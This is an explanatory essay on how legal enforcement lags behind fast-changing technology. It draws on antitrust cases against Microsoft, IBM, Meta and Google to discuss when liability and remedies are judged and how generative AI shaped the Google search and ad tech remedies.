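# Keeping AI oversight relevant when the technology changes during enforcement

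## Why legal proceedings fall behind the technology they address

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) through legislation, regulators who write and apply detailed rules, and courts that decide individual cases. These processes take years, and AI companies change their products faster than that, so a court or regulator can end up ruling on a system that nobody uses any more. The problem is older than AI, and much of the evidence on it comes from antitrust law, which forbids companies to restrict competition unfairly, because antitrust authorities have been taking computer companies to court for decades.

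Scholars of technology law call this lag the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a problem "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Andrew Askland gives privacy law as an example in his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which Marchant edited with Allenby and Herkert. Legislators draft privacy rules around a "snapshot" of information technology, and companies' practices then change until the wording no longer covers them.

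### The stages of a proceeding

A contested case starts with a complaint or an authority's own suspicion, which the authority then investigates. A court, or in some systems the authority itself, decides whether the company broke the law (liability) and, if so, what to order (the remedy). The company usually appeals, and must then carry out whatever parts of the order are upheld.

*United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), a decision by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, recounts one well-documented example. In July 1994 the Department of Justice sued Microsoft over its licensing terms, among other things. The two sides settled with a consent decree, a court order whose terms the parties agree on and which the court can enforce and modify. Three years later the department returned to court, arguing that Microsoft had broken the decree by bundling its Internet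 Explorer browser with Windows 95. On May 18, 1998, while that dispute was still on appeal, the department and a group of states filed new complaints under the antitrust statute itself. The department lost the appeal over the decree shortly afterward.

The trial judge hurried the case by limiting each side to 12 witnesses plus two for rebuttal, taking their main testimony in writing, and opening the trial five months after the complaints. The trial still ran for 76 days, and nearly four months of mediation failed. The judge ruled on liability on April 3, 2000, and on June 7 he ordered the company split into two businesses. The order was on hold during the appeal, which took another year. On June 28, 2001, the appeals court threw out the order and sent the question of remedy to a different judge, so there was still no remedy in force three years after the complaints.

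The D.C. Circuit found it noteworthy that a case of that size had taken only three years, and cited another computer case that had needed six. But the judges were troubled that just over six years had passed since the first conduct at issue, because "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". About half of that time had passed before anyone filed the complaints.

Investigations take time mainly because the authority has to prove its case with evidence that the company holds. The European Court of Auditors' *The Commission's EU merger control and antitrust proceedings* (2020) examined how the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, handled cases between 2010 and 2019. The Commission took about four years on average to get from registering a case to a formal decision, and up to eight years in several cases. The report attributes some of the delay to the Commission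 and some to the companies. Certain companies repeatedly asked for extensions, or answered requests for information four to eight months late, and in the worst instances a year and a half late. Others prolonged cases by offering commitments that would not have solved the problem. EU law sets no deadline for these investigations.

The average length of an investigation depends on the start date used. *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives an average of five years for the same kinds of investigation.

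The right to be heard slows decisions on both liability and remedy, but a judge who limits it risks having the remedy overturned. In the Microsoft case, the judge refused to hold an evidentiary hearing on the proposed break-up and adopted the government's plan without substantive change. This saved perhaps a few months, but it was one reason the D.C. Circuit cancelled the whole order. The court held that it would have done so for this reason alone, even if every finding against Microsoft had stood. It reasoned partly that the technology market had changed since the trial and that a hearing would have updated the facts. A US court faced the same difficulty when it had to choose a remedy for Google's search monopoly after AI chatbots had become popular.

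Appeals then add more years. The Commission fined Google in 2017 over its shopping search results. Google was still appealing in 2020, a decade after the investigation began, according to the Star Tribune's *EU auditors*. Some appeals have merit, though. In most years of the 2010s, the EU courts upheld the Commission at least in part in more than 80% of the cases they decided, which leaves a good number in which the company was right.

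Compliance comes last, and it can lead to a new dispute about what the order means, as in the 1997 action over Windows 95.

### Why legislation is no faster

Legislation takes time because legislators have to consult everyone a law would affect, agree on a text and often leave the technical detail to others. They also wait on purpose. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, Margan gives two reasons: early rules may stifle a technology that is still taking shape, and regulators want to see whether it will last before they spend effort on it.

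The EU's reform of its own antitrust procedure, meant partly to speed up proceedings, will take about five years at best, on the Commission's 2025 timetable. The Commission opened a first consultation on June 30, 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Feedback on performance of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2022). It commissioned a supporting study that December, which involved more than 250 interviews, as its *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* records, and finished its evaluation in September 2024. A second consultation followed in July 2025. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned a proposal for the third quarter of 2026 and expected agreement among member states in 2027 at the earliest.

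Technical standards, which companies can use to show that they comply with a law, can add to the delay. European standards take six years to develop on average, and the Commission wants to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Technology can also change while legislators are negotiating, as it did when ChatGPT appeared and the EU had to redesign part of its draft AI Act.

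### The Collingridge dilemma

Faster procedure would reduce the pacing problem but not a second difficulty, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In Croy's reconstruction of the argument (*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996), people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and can still change it. These conditions seldom hold together. While a technology is young and easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, as Collingridge's book puts it in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. By the time the consequences are clear, control is expensive and slow.

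Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or urban smog as problems. By the time everybody could see them, other technologies depended on the car and would have had to change with it. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political cause: over time, people and companies acquire an interest in the technology and defend it.

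Regulators lack evidence about a technology's effects when it is new, and by the time the evidence exists, they lack the leverage to control it. A court that could decide in a week would still have to choose between acting early and waiting, and would more often have to decide before the evidence existed.

Collingridge advised favoring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that in a technology's early years nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908, no one could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars. Croy also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because what people know about most technologies falls somewhere between total ignorance and hindsight. In 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than anyone could have forecast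 those of the first cars.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* draws on more cases to make a related point, that a new technology can cause harm in a familiar way. Regulators can limit the known pollutants from a novel engine without understanding the engine. The article finds control hardest where the capabilities in question are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI models seem to present both kinds of problem. Fraud committed with such a model is a familiar harm, but the capabilities of the next model are much less familiar.

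### Three kinds of failure

"The law is out of date" can describe quite different situations, and they call for different repairs.

A product may be gone by the time a case about it ends. Suppose a regulator spends five years proving that a company's voice assistant recorded people without consent, then orders a new consent screen, but the company withdrew the assistant two years before the order. Complying would change nothing for anyone, although the regulator may still have good reason to impose a fine or to establish that the practice was illegal.

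The harm may also move to another product before the court rules. For example, a court might forbid a company to collect children's voices through its tutoring app when the children are already talking to the company's new toy, which stores the same kind of recordings. The app still exists and the order still applies to it, but the order doesn't cover the toy. An order that prohibited the practice, rather than just its use in the app, would have covered both.

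Third, the category on which the rule rests may no longer make sense. A statute might require a safety test for each AI model before its release. A few years later, companies might sell services that combine dozens of models and adjust them every day. Nobody could then identify a single model to test or name its release date. Broader wording does not help much, because legislators have to decide afresh what companies should test, and when.

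### How many generations late?

Suppose an order is issued *D* years after the complaint and binds for *T* years, and each generation of the technology lasts *g* years. The order then begins *D*/*g* generations after the complaint and ends (*D* + *T*)/*g* generations after it.

If *D* = 5, close to the European average, and *T* = 6, then with a new generation every year, the order starts 5 generations late and ends after 11. With a new generation every six months, it starts 10 generations late and ends after 22, even though the legal calendar is the same.

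A new generation matters only if it changes something the order depends on. Suppose the order depends on a fact about the technology that stays true for *k* generations after the complaint. The order is then useful for *kg* − *D* years, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of *T*.

| Generation length (*g*) | Order begins | Order ends | Useful years if *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 generations late | after 11 generations | 3 of 6 |
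| 6 months | 10 generations late | after 22 generations | 0 of 6 |

The value of 8 is arbitrary, but halving *g* can remove all of an order's benefit, not just half.

The calculation starts at the complaint, although the harm may already be years old by then. It also treats every generation as equally disruptive, although an exclusive distribution contract may work the same way through ten versions of a product. Most importantly, it leaves out harms that persist. A company that gained its users or data unlawfully keeps the advantage after the original product is gone. The D.C. Circuit recognized this distinction when it described conduct that innovation had made obsolete, "although by no means harmless".

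Adam Thierer, a critic of regulation, argues in The Bridge (2018) that the market made the case against Microsoft moot, since Firefox and Chrome became real competitors to Internet Explorer without any regulatory remedy. He adds that innovators can see the pacing problem as a "pacing benefit". The dates do not support him well, because Firefox came out in 2004 and Chrome in 2008, years after the appeal. The violation that the appeals court upheld also concerned Microsoft's monopoly in operating systems, which a new browser does not by itself end. His stronger point is that multi-year investigations can produce remedies for a market that no longer exists.

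### Remedies and general rules

Remedies and general rules can both go out of date. A remedy binds the companies in the case and is based on proven facts about their past conduct, though it may also guide later cases, as the European Court of Auditors notes of the Commission's decisions. A general rule is based on a forecast and binds everyone in a category, including companies that do not exist yet. In Collingridge's terms, the problem is mostly late control for remedies and early ignorance for general rules.

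A court can modify a consent decree after hearing a handful of parties, but changing a statute usually requires the legislature. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. It assumed such substances were rare, but scientists soon learned that they were not. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, the courts repeatedly refused to let them, and Congress did not change the law until 1996. Experience with revisable court orders is therefore little help in revising a statute, though lessons about wording, such as naming the practice and not the product, still apply fairly well to statutes.

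General rules have one advantage in timing because they can apply before the harm occurs. Under EU merger control, for example, companies must notify large mergers and wait for approval. The Commission met its legal deadline in every merger the auditors sampled. Companies that want to merge have reason to answer questions promptly, whereas a company under investigation for something it is already doing often gains from each month of delay. But if a company breaks a general rule, the authority has to investigate, prove the breach and defend its decision on appeal, so most of *D* still applies.

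## Deciding whether the law was broken when the market has since changed

Before a court can order a remedy, it must find that the company broke the law, and in a fast-changing market that finding can depend on the date at which the court assesses the company's position. A company may have been a monopolist when it acted, or when the authority sued, but not by the time of the trial. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, lost a major case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, after the judge ruled that only Meta's present position counted.

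### FTC v. Meta

Meta, then called Facebook, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC approved both purchases but sued over them in December 2020, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) recounts. The agency alleged that since 2011 Meta had held a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps people use to keep up with friends and family, and had protected it by buying the two companies most likely to threaten it. In the FTC's view, only Snapchat and a small app called MeWe competed with Facebook and Instagram in that market.

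Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in 2021 because the FTC had asserted the monopoly without facts to support it. He let an amended version go ahead in 2022, held a trial of more than six weeks in spring 2025, and ruled for Meta that November. He decided only which market Meta competed in and whether it had a monopoly there, not whether the purchases were anticompetitive.

### Why past power was not enough

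The FTC sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency go to federal court without first using its own administrative process. It may sue when it has "reason to believe" that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" a law it enforces. The court may issue a permanent injunction "after proper proof".

Boasberg read these phrases together to mean that the FTC must ultimately prove the same thing it needed reason to believe at the start, a current or imminent violation, but by a higher standard of evidence. The alleged violation was monopolization, which requires both that the company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by some means other than competing on the merits. A current violation therefore requires current monopoly power.

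Boasberg had accepted in 2021 that the FTC could in principle challenge an old merger as long as the buyer still held what it had bought. But under the FTC's theory, keeping Instagram in 2025 broke the law only if Meta was still a monopolist in 2025.

As a fallback, the FTC argued that a court could issue an injunction against the lingering harm from a violation that was already over. Boasberg answered that this "might be a sensible statutory scheme", but that Congress had not passed it.

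He also wrote that personal social networking may have been a separate market in 2020, or when Facebook made its purchases. His judgment therefore does not settle whether Meta once had an illegal monopoly.

### The evidence of change

By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. They spent most of their time on both apps watching video, largely short clips by strangers that an AI system had picked for them. Meta had added these clips, called Reels, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021 to compete with TikTok. In the two years to January 2025, the share of time spent on friends' content fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram.

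Boasberg gave several causes for the change. Smartphone ownership rose from 35% of Americans in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and people moved their conversations into group chats. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video. Recommendation algorithms improved. Users' friend lists filled up with people they no longer knew, and posting in public became less popular. TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018, built its app around recommended video, and Meta copied it.

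Boasberg still had to decide whether TikTok and Meta were in the same market. Courts usually test this by asking whether a hypothetical company that controlled all the products in a proposed market would profit from raising prices by about 5%. Facebook and Instagram are free, so Boasberg asked instead whether their owner would profit from making them about 5% worse, for example by adding advertisements. If enough users would leave for TikTok to make this unprofitable, TikTok belongs in the market. Nobody had measured this directly, so he relied on what people did when an app became costly or unavailable.

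The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, ran the experiment that Boasberg trusted most. List tracked the phone use of 6,000 people for four weeks. For the next four weeks, he paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, while a control group got a fixed weekly payment. Those paid to cut back reduced their time on the app by about two-thirds. List then divided each other app's share of the freed time by its share of the person's time before the experiment. A ratio above 1 meant that people were choosing the app as a replacement, not just keeping to their habits. When people cut back on Facebook, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat. When they cut back on Instagram, TikTok had the highest ratio, 2.7.

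Four interruptions of service provided natural experiments.

| Interruption | Result |
|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018 (90 minutes) | Time on Facebook rose 7% |
| TikTok ban in India, from 2020 | After nine months, time on Facebook was up more than 60% and on Instagram 150% |
| Outage of Meta's apps, October 2021 (several hours) | TikTok gained the most use, then YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
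| TikTok shutdown in the US, January 2025 (about half a day) | Use of Instagram rose 58% or 72%, and of Facebook 10% or 12%, depending on the measure |

To estimate what would have happened in India without the ban, List built a "synthetic" India, a weighted average of other countries whose earlier use of the apps had followed the same pattern. In that comparison group, time on Facebook did not change over the nine months, and time on Instagram rose only about 25%.

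Boasberg conceded that none of these events was a 5% decline in quality. The bans and outages removed an app altogether, most of them were short, and India is a different market. The FTC added that customers of a company already charging a monopoly price are closer to leaving, which makes rivals look like better substitutes than they would be under competition. Boasberg replied that this could not explain why users ranked TikTok and YouTube so high, or why they moved to Meta's apps when TikTok disappeared. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which filed a brief urging the appeals court to set the judgment aside, objects that he relied on Meta's experiments to decide the question.

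The evidence was consistent, and the FTC offered no measurements of its own to counter it. Some of the evidence came from YouTube's outage and the start of India's TikTok ban, both before the FTC sued in December 2020, so Meta would have had an argument even if Boasberg had judged the market as of the filing date. That argument would have been weaker, because TikTok had 93 million monthly users in the United States in September 2020, compared with more than 170 million by early 2025.

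### Cases in which the past still counts

The timing rule comes from the wording of Section 13(b), but other plaintiffs sue under other laws. The Justice Department brings its monopolization cases under the Sherman Act, which has no "is violating, or is about to violate" condition. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Meta, agrees in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that when anyone other than the FTC seeks an injunction under the Sherman Act, courts do not assess the company's conduct as of the final decision.

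State governments and private companies can seek injunctions under the Clayton Act, another antitrust statute. Texas, 27 other states and the District of Columbia list examples of such suits in the Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, the District of Columbia, Delaware, Florida* (2026), which supports the FTC. In one, the plaintiffs sued a carmaker in January 1988, and the appeals court looked at its market share from 1983 to 1987. The list is less conclusive than it looks because the states do not claim that the market in any of these cases had changed between the complaint and the verdict.

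A Justice Department case may also be vulnerable to the argument. Boasberg cited the Supreme Court's 1920 decision in the department's suit against U.S. Steel, in which the justices said they should consider what the company "has now power to do and is doing".

Claims for damages concern past harm. A customer who paid too much two years ago has still lost the money even if the monopoly ended last year, so the plaintiff has to prove monopoly power during the period of the harm rather than at the time of trial. Facebook users have brought their own private monopolization suit and were asking an appeals court to revive it in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026).

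The FTC can challenge past conduct in its administrative process, because the statute for that process covers a company that "has been or is using" an unfair method of competition. It might therefore win in one forum and lose in the other on the same facts.

### The appeal

The FTC announced its appeal on January 20, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) quotes the agency's spokesman as saying that Meta's market power had been on full display "in 2020".

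In its opening brief in May, quoted in MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026), the FTC argued that no other court had required it to prove a violation as of the time of the decision. It accused Boasberg of confusing whether Meta broke the law with what to do about it, and warned that his approach would leave courts unable to remedy past violations that still cause harm. On the FTC's reading, the words "is violating" determine when it may sue and don't apply after it has filed.

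The Chamber of Commerce relies on a unanimous 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The Court held that Section 13(b) does not let the FTC recover money, partly because Congress had written "is violating" and not "has violated". The FTC answers that the case was about money, not injunctions. But five days after the decision, the agency complained to Congress that courts would not grant it injunctions against conduct that had stopped, and asked it to add the words "has violated". The House passed the change in July 2021 but the Senate did not, and a House member introduced a new bill to make the same change in July 2026.

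Boasberg seems to have the stronger argument about the wording, though the states say that no appeals court has yet applied Section 13(b)'s standard to an antitrust injunction. The FTC was still pressing to revive the case on October 6, 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026), and the D.C. Circuit had not yet ruled. Even if the FTC wins the argument over which date counts, it will still have to prove that Meta was a monopolist in 2020.

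### Does judging by present facts reward delay?

The states warn that a company could escape liability by delaying the verdict until the market had changed. They add that the company, which controls most of the evidence, could volunteer new figures when its market share fell and resist updating them when its share rose.

Little in the history of the Meta case suggests that Meta delayed it or changed its apps in order to win. The FTC waited eight years after the Instagram purchase before it sued, and its first complaint failed because of how the FTC drafted it. Meta spent around $4 billion on Reels in 2024, and Reels carried fewer advertisements than the posts they replaced, which a company is unlikely to accept just to win a lawsuit. Still, a company that expects its market to change has an incentive to delay, because it gains something from every postponement.

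The Chamber of Commerce replies that a monopoly that disappears before trial has lost to competition, which is what antitrust law is for. An injunction exists to stop a violation, so if there is none, a break-up "stops nothing; it only destroys years of work". To deal with delay, judges can set tight schedules and punish obstruction, and the FTC can ask for a preliminary injunction.

This reply is persuasive about break-ups, but it assumes that a court cannot find a violation without ordering a break-up. The D.C. Circuit treated the two separately in the 2001 Microsoft appeal. The judges said that firms, products and markets would probably have changed dramatically by the time a court could assess liability. They treated this as a difficulty in designing remedies and still upheld the main finding against Microsoft. They wrote that even where a court can do little about the future, the government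 has an interest "in defining the contours of the antitrust laws" so that other firms know what is allowed. They added that the threat of private damages claims would still deter violations.

A company may also keep what it gained unlawfully after its monopoly has gone. In *Schine Chain Theatres v. United States*, a 1948 case about cinema chains, the Supreme Court reasoned that if judges only forbade repeating the illegal conduct, those who had built empires unlawfully "could preserve them intact".

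Judging liability as of the date of the complaint and the remedy as of the date of the trial addresses both concerns better than using a single date. A court could then find that a company broke the law but order no remedy if none would help. However, the parties may spend years on a case that ends only in a statement of what the law was.

The Justice Department's suit against IBM lasted thirteen years and ended without a finding that other companies could learn from. The department sued in January 1969, accusing IBM of monopolizing general-purpose computers. The trial opened in 1975, and the judge had still not ruled when the department dropped the case in January 1982. By then minicomputers had spread, and IBM had launched its own personal computer a few months earlier. William Baxter, the head of the department's antitrust division, said the case was without merit, so the change in the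 industry was not the official reason for dropping it.

### A model withdrawn before judgment

Section 13(b) covers consumer protection as well as antitrust, so the dispute over dates could matter in many AI cases. Suppose a company advertises an AI model as safe for children when it knows the model isn't. The FTC sues in 2027, the company withdraws the model in 2028, and the case reaches trial in 2030.

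Under Boasberg's reading, the FTC would lose unless it could show that the company was still making such claims or was about to. It might be able to show this with evidence about the model's successor, but it would have to investigate that new product during the lawsuit, and the company could replace that one too.

If the filing date decided liability, the FTC could win on the 2027 facts, and the court would then ask whether an order was still worthwhile. Under the Supreme Court's test in *United States v. W.T. Grant Co.* (1953), when a company says it has stopped, a court considers whether its promise to comply is sincere, how effectively it has stopped, and how serious the past violations were. A company that takes a model offline but keeps its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can usually put it back into service quickly, so a judge could reasonably give the withdrawal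 little credit. If the company had deleted the weights and stopped making the advertising claims, the court might have nothing left to order.

The withdrawal would have little effect on a parent who sued for damages. The parent would still have a claim for what happened before it, though the withdrawal would limit the amount by ending the period of harm.

If the company withdrew the model before the FTC sued, there would be no current violation even on the filing date. The FTC would then have to use its administrative process unless the company was about to repeat the conduct.

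A monopolization case would differ, because withdrawing one model does not end a monopoly if customers move to the company's next one. The company would have to show that rivals had taken its place, as Meta did with TikTok and YouTube. But for claims about a particular model's behavior or advertising, the states' worry about delay applies more strongly than it did in the Meta case, because AI companies routinely retire old models, which costs far less than rebuilding a social network around video.

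## Choosing a remedy for a market that has changed since the lawsuit

A market can also change after a court has ruled against a company. The judge then has to use findings about the earlier market to write an order for the future. In the US case over Google's search engine, AI chatbots emerged as possible competitors between the trial on liability and the hearing on remedies.

Judges in such cases usually choose between two kinds of remedy. A structural remedy changes who owns a business, typically by making the company sell part of it. A conduct remedy regulates what the company does, for example by banning certain contracts.

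### The search case

The Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google on October 20, 2020, and a second group of states followed that December. They accused it of protecting a monopoly in general search engines, which cover the whole web, by paying to be the default, the search engine people get unless they change it. In 2021 Google paid phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers, including Apple, more than $26 billion for default placement, according to Judge Amit Mehta's opinion on remedies, *United States v. Google LLC* (2025).

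The liability trial began in September 2023 and lasted nine weeks (Department of Justice, 2025). In August 2024, Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. About half of all US searches went through defaults that the contracts covered, so rivals received fewer queries and collected less of the data on searches and clicks that search engines use to improve their results. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020.

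Mehta held a 15-day hearing on remedies in spring 2025 and announced his decision that September. The two sides then disagreed about how to word the final judgment, which he entered on December 5, 2025, just over five years after the first complaint.

### What changed between the two hearings

Mehta wrote, "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case." OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a year before the first trial, but no witness at that trial testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines. The first witness at the remedies hearing presented it as one.

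The evidence on how far chatbots had replaced search was mixed. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT was handling 1.2 billion queries a day and its own chatbot, Gemini, about 140 million. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's US queries had risen by 1.5 to 2% since it began putting AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. People seldom used chatbots to reach a particular website or to shop. No rival had taken market share from Google, and no new search engine had entered the market.

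Mehta therefore had to decide how much weight to give a threat that might or might not grow. He acknowledged his discomfort in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2025), writing that judges normally rule on historic facts but that the parties wanted him "to gaze into a crystal ball and look to the future".

### How AI affected the remedy

Lima-Strong (2025), in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, counts AI among the biggest factors in the case. AI did influence what Judge Mehta ordered, but less uniformly than the title suggests.

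AI mattered most to Mehta's decision on payments. The plaintiffs wanted to stop Google from making any payments for default placement. Mehta agreed that a ban could open the market, but he expected it to hurt the companies that receive the money. He thought most would probably keep Google as the default because it was the best search engine, and Google would save tens of billions of dollars in payments to Apple alone. Companies that switched would probably earn less from a weaker search engine. In either case, he feared higher phone prices and less innovation.

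Mehta added that letting the payments continue was "more palatable" than it would have been at the end of the first trial. Microsoft's chief executive had testified at that trial that investors treated internet search as Silicon Valley's "biggest no fly zone". By 2025, companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that could compete with it. This gave Mehta "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors for distribution".

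Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome, Google's browser, whose default setting accounts for a fifth of US searches, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Under the D.C. Circuit's Microsoft precedent, a structural remedy requires stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly to last. Mehta found that Google's quality and lawful business decisions had also played an important part in sustaining it. He also thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky" because Chrome depends on Google's computing systems for logins, security and much else.

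AI also made the order broader. Google argued that chatbots were outside the markets it had monopolized. Mehta included them because they answer many of the same questions as search engines, and because Google was already combining the two. He wanted to stop Google from using its dominance in search to win the market for chatbots.

These two uses of AI are compatible, because if a chatbot can take searches away from Google, Google has a reason to seek exclusive control over the places where people find chatbots. But the decision on payments also covers AI products, so Google may pay a phone maker to feature Gemini as long as the contract is short-term and doesn't exclude competitors.

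### What the order requires

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) bans exclusive deals for Google's search engine, Chrome, its voice assistant and its generative AI products. For example, Google may not refuse to license its app store to a phone maker that declines to install Gemini, or pay a phone maker to keep a rival chatbot off its phones. Agreements that tie payment to placement must end within a year, so a company that launches a better product in 2028 could bid for most defaults by 2029.

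The parties disagreed about how to define a generative AI product. The plaintiffs' definition covered anything that used the technology, so it would have included Gmail and Google Photos. Google's covered a few specific kinds of product, such as mobile apps. Mehta explained in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (December 2025) that he chose a test based on what a product does. The order covers a generative AI product if one of its principal functions is to answer questions on a wide variety of topics from publicly available information. A chatbot built into a pair of glasses would presumably qualify.

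The order also gives "Qualified Competitors" access to data. To qualify, a company must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for search or search advertising. Because of the words "or with", AI companies that don't run a traditional search engine can qualify. Competitors must requalify every year, because Google feared that some would take the data and abandon their plans. Mehta expected that Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI would have no trouble meeting the requirements.

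Google must give each of them a list of the web pages in its index, with details such as when it last visited each page and how likely the page is to be spam. It doesn't have to hand over the pages' contents. It must also share the data behind Glue, a large log of queries and how people responded to the results, and RankEmbed, an AI model that helps rank pages. Competitors may use all this to improve chatbots as well as search engines.

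Competitors can license Google's search results for five years while they build their own systems. They may use these results for up to 40% of their US queries in the first year, and the cap falls after that.

Google pays for a five-member technical committee that monitors its compliance and has access to its source code. The judgment lasts six years, while Google wanted three and the plaintiffs asked for up to ten.

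Some of these terms will become outdated sooner than others. Google must share its list of web pages only once. The plaintiffs asked for regular updates, but Mehta reasoned that a single disclosure would be enough to help competitors build their own index. Google must share the user data at least twice, and the court will decide how often. Several terms of the license for search results depend on what Google offered other customers when Mehta entered the judgment, so competitors have no clear right to features Google adds later.

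The license also covers only queries from "human end users" and excludes "synthetic queries". A chatbot often turns one question into several searches, and an AI agent may run searches that nobody typed. If the court treats these searches as synthetic, the license will become less useful as more people leave their searching to AI.

Mehta wrote that he was "prepared to revisit a payment ban (or a lesser remedy)" if the order does not substantially restore competition. He did not set a date for doing so or say how he would measure whether competition had been restored.

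The plaintiffs had proposed a firmer conditional remedy for Android, Google's phone operating system. If they showed after five years that competition had not substantially increased, Google would have had to sell Android unless it proved that owning it had contributed little to the problem. Mehta refused, mainly because nobody had alleged that Google's ownership of Android harmed competition in search. Applying the same condition to the payments would have avoided that objection, because the payments were part of the illegal contracts. He also rejected a general clause against circumvention as too vague, so the plaintiffs may struggle to challenge a new tactic that has the same effect as a banned one.

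### The appeals and the disputes over compliance

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, the government asked the D.C. Circuit to uphold the finding of monopoly but overturn the decision to let Google keep sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google would otherwise remain free "to buy tomorrow's defaults" with what it gained illegally, as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to throw out the whole case, arguing that it won its position by competing on the merits, which "never violates the antitrust laws", as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October.

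The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to prioritize the search appeals and hear argument as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Meanwhile, the parties are arguing before Mehta about what the order means. Google told him that the enforcers were demanding measures beyond anything he had envisaged, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Such disputes can considerably delay the order's benefits. Before Google shares any user data, the plaintiffs must consult the technical committee and decide on the privacy safeguards, which Google then has up to six months to build.

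### The ad tech ruling

A second federal judge, Leonie Brinkema in Virginia, refused to break up Google's advertising technology business on September 2, 2026. The case concerned the systems that sell advertising space on websites other than Google's. In April 2025, she had found that Google illegally monopolized both the software that publishers use to manage their advertising space (Google's is called DFP) and the exchanges that auction it (Google's is AdX). The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX and, if that did not work, the rest of DFP.

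| | Search | Ad tech |
|---|---|---|
| First complaint | October 2020 | January 2023 |
| Liability ruling | August 2024 | April 2025 |
| Order on remedies | December 2025 | September 2026 |
| Sale the plaintiffs sought | Chrome, with Android possibly to follow | AdX, with DFP possibly to follow |
| Term they sought | Up to 10 years | 15 years |
| Term ordered | 6 years | 6 years |

When the court unsealed Brinkema's opinion, TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reported that she had called a sale "neither realistic nor needed". She ordered Google to make its products work with competitors' products and to share more auction data with publishers.

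Brinkema's main reasons for not ordering a sale concerned the remedy itself. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists and criticizes them. Brinkema thought a sale would be too complex, and that data sharing and compatible products would achieve the same result. She noted that the plaintiffs had no committed buyer. She also accepted Google's argument that courts do not use forced sales to remedy illegal tying (making customers take one product to get another).

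Brinkema also counted speed and market change as reasons against a break-up. She acknowledged that AI had not yet changed ad tech as much as search, but wrote that a long break-up could be overtaken by "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI", as quoted by TechSpot. She had raised the same concern at trial, saying that nobody could confidently predict what the market would look like in three to five years, according to Digiday. A sale would almost certainly have been on hold during Google's appeal, which could take years.

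This reasoning has two problems. First, it rewards delay, as the states warned in the Meta case, because the longer an appeal is likely to take, the weaker the argument for a sale becomes.

Second, AI may disrupt a market without weakening the monopolist. Montoya quotes Brinkema's concern that AI could "threaten the stability and growth" of display advertising on the open web. If people get answers from chatbots and visit fewer websites, publishers will have less ad space to sell, but Google could still control the auctions for what remains. In the search case, by contrast, Mehta hoped that AI companies would take business from Google itself.

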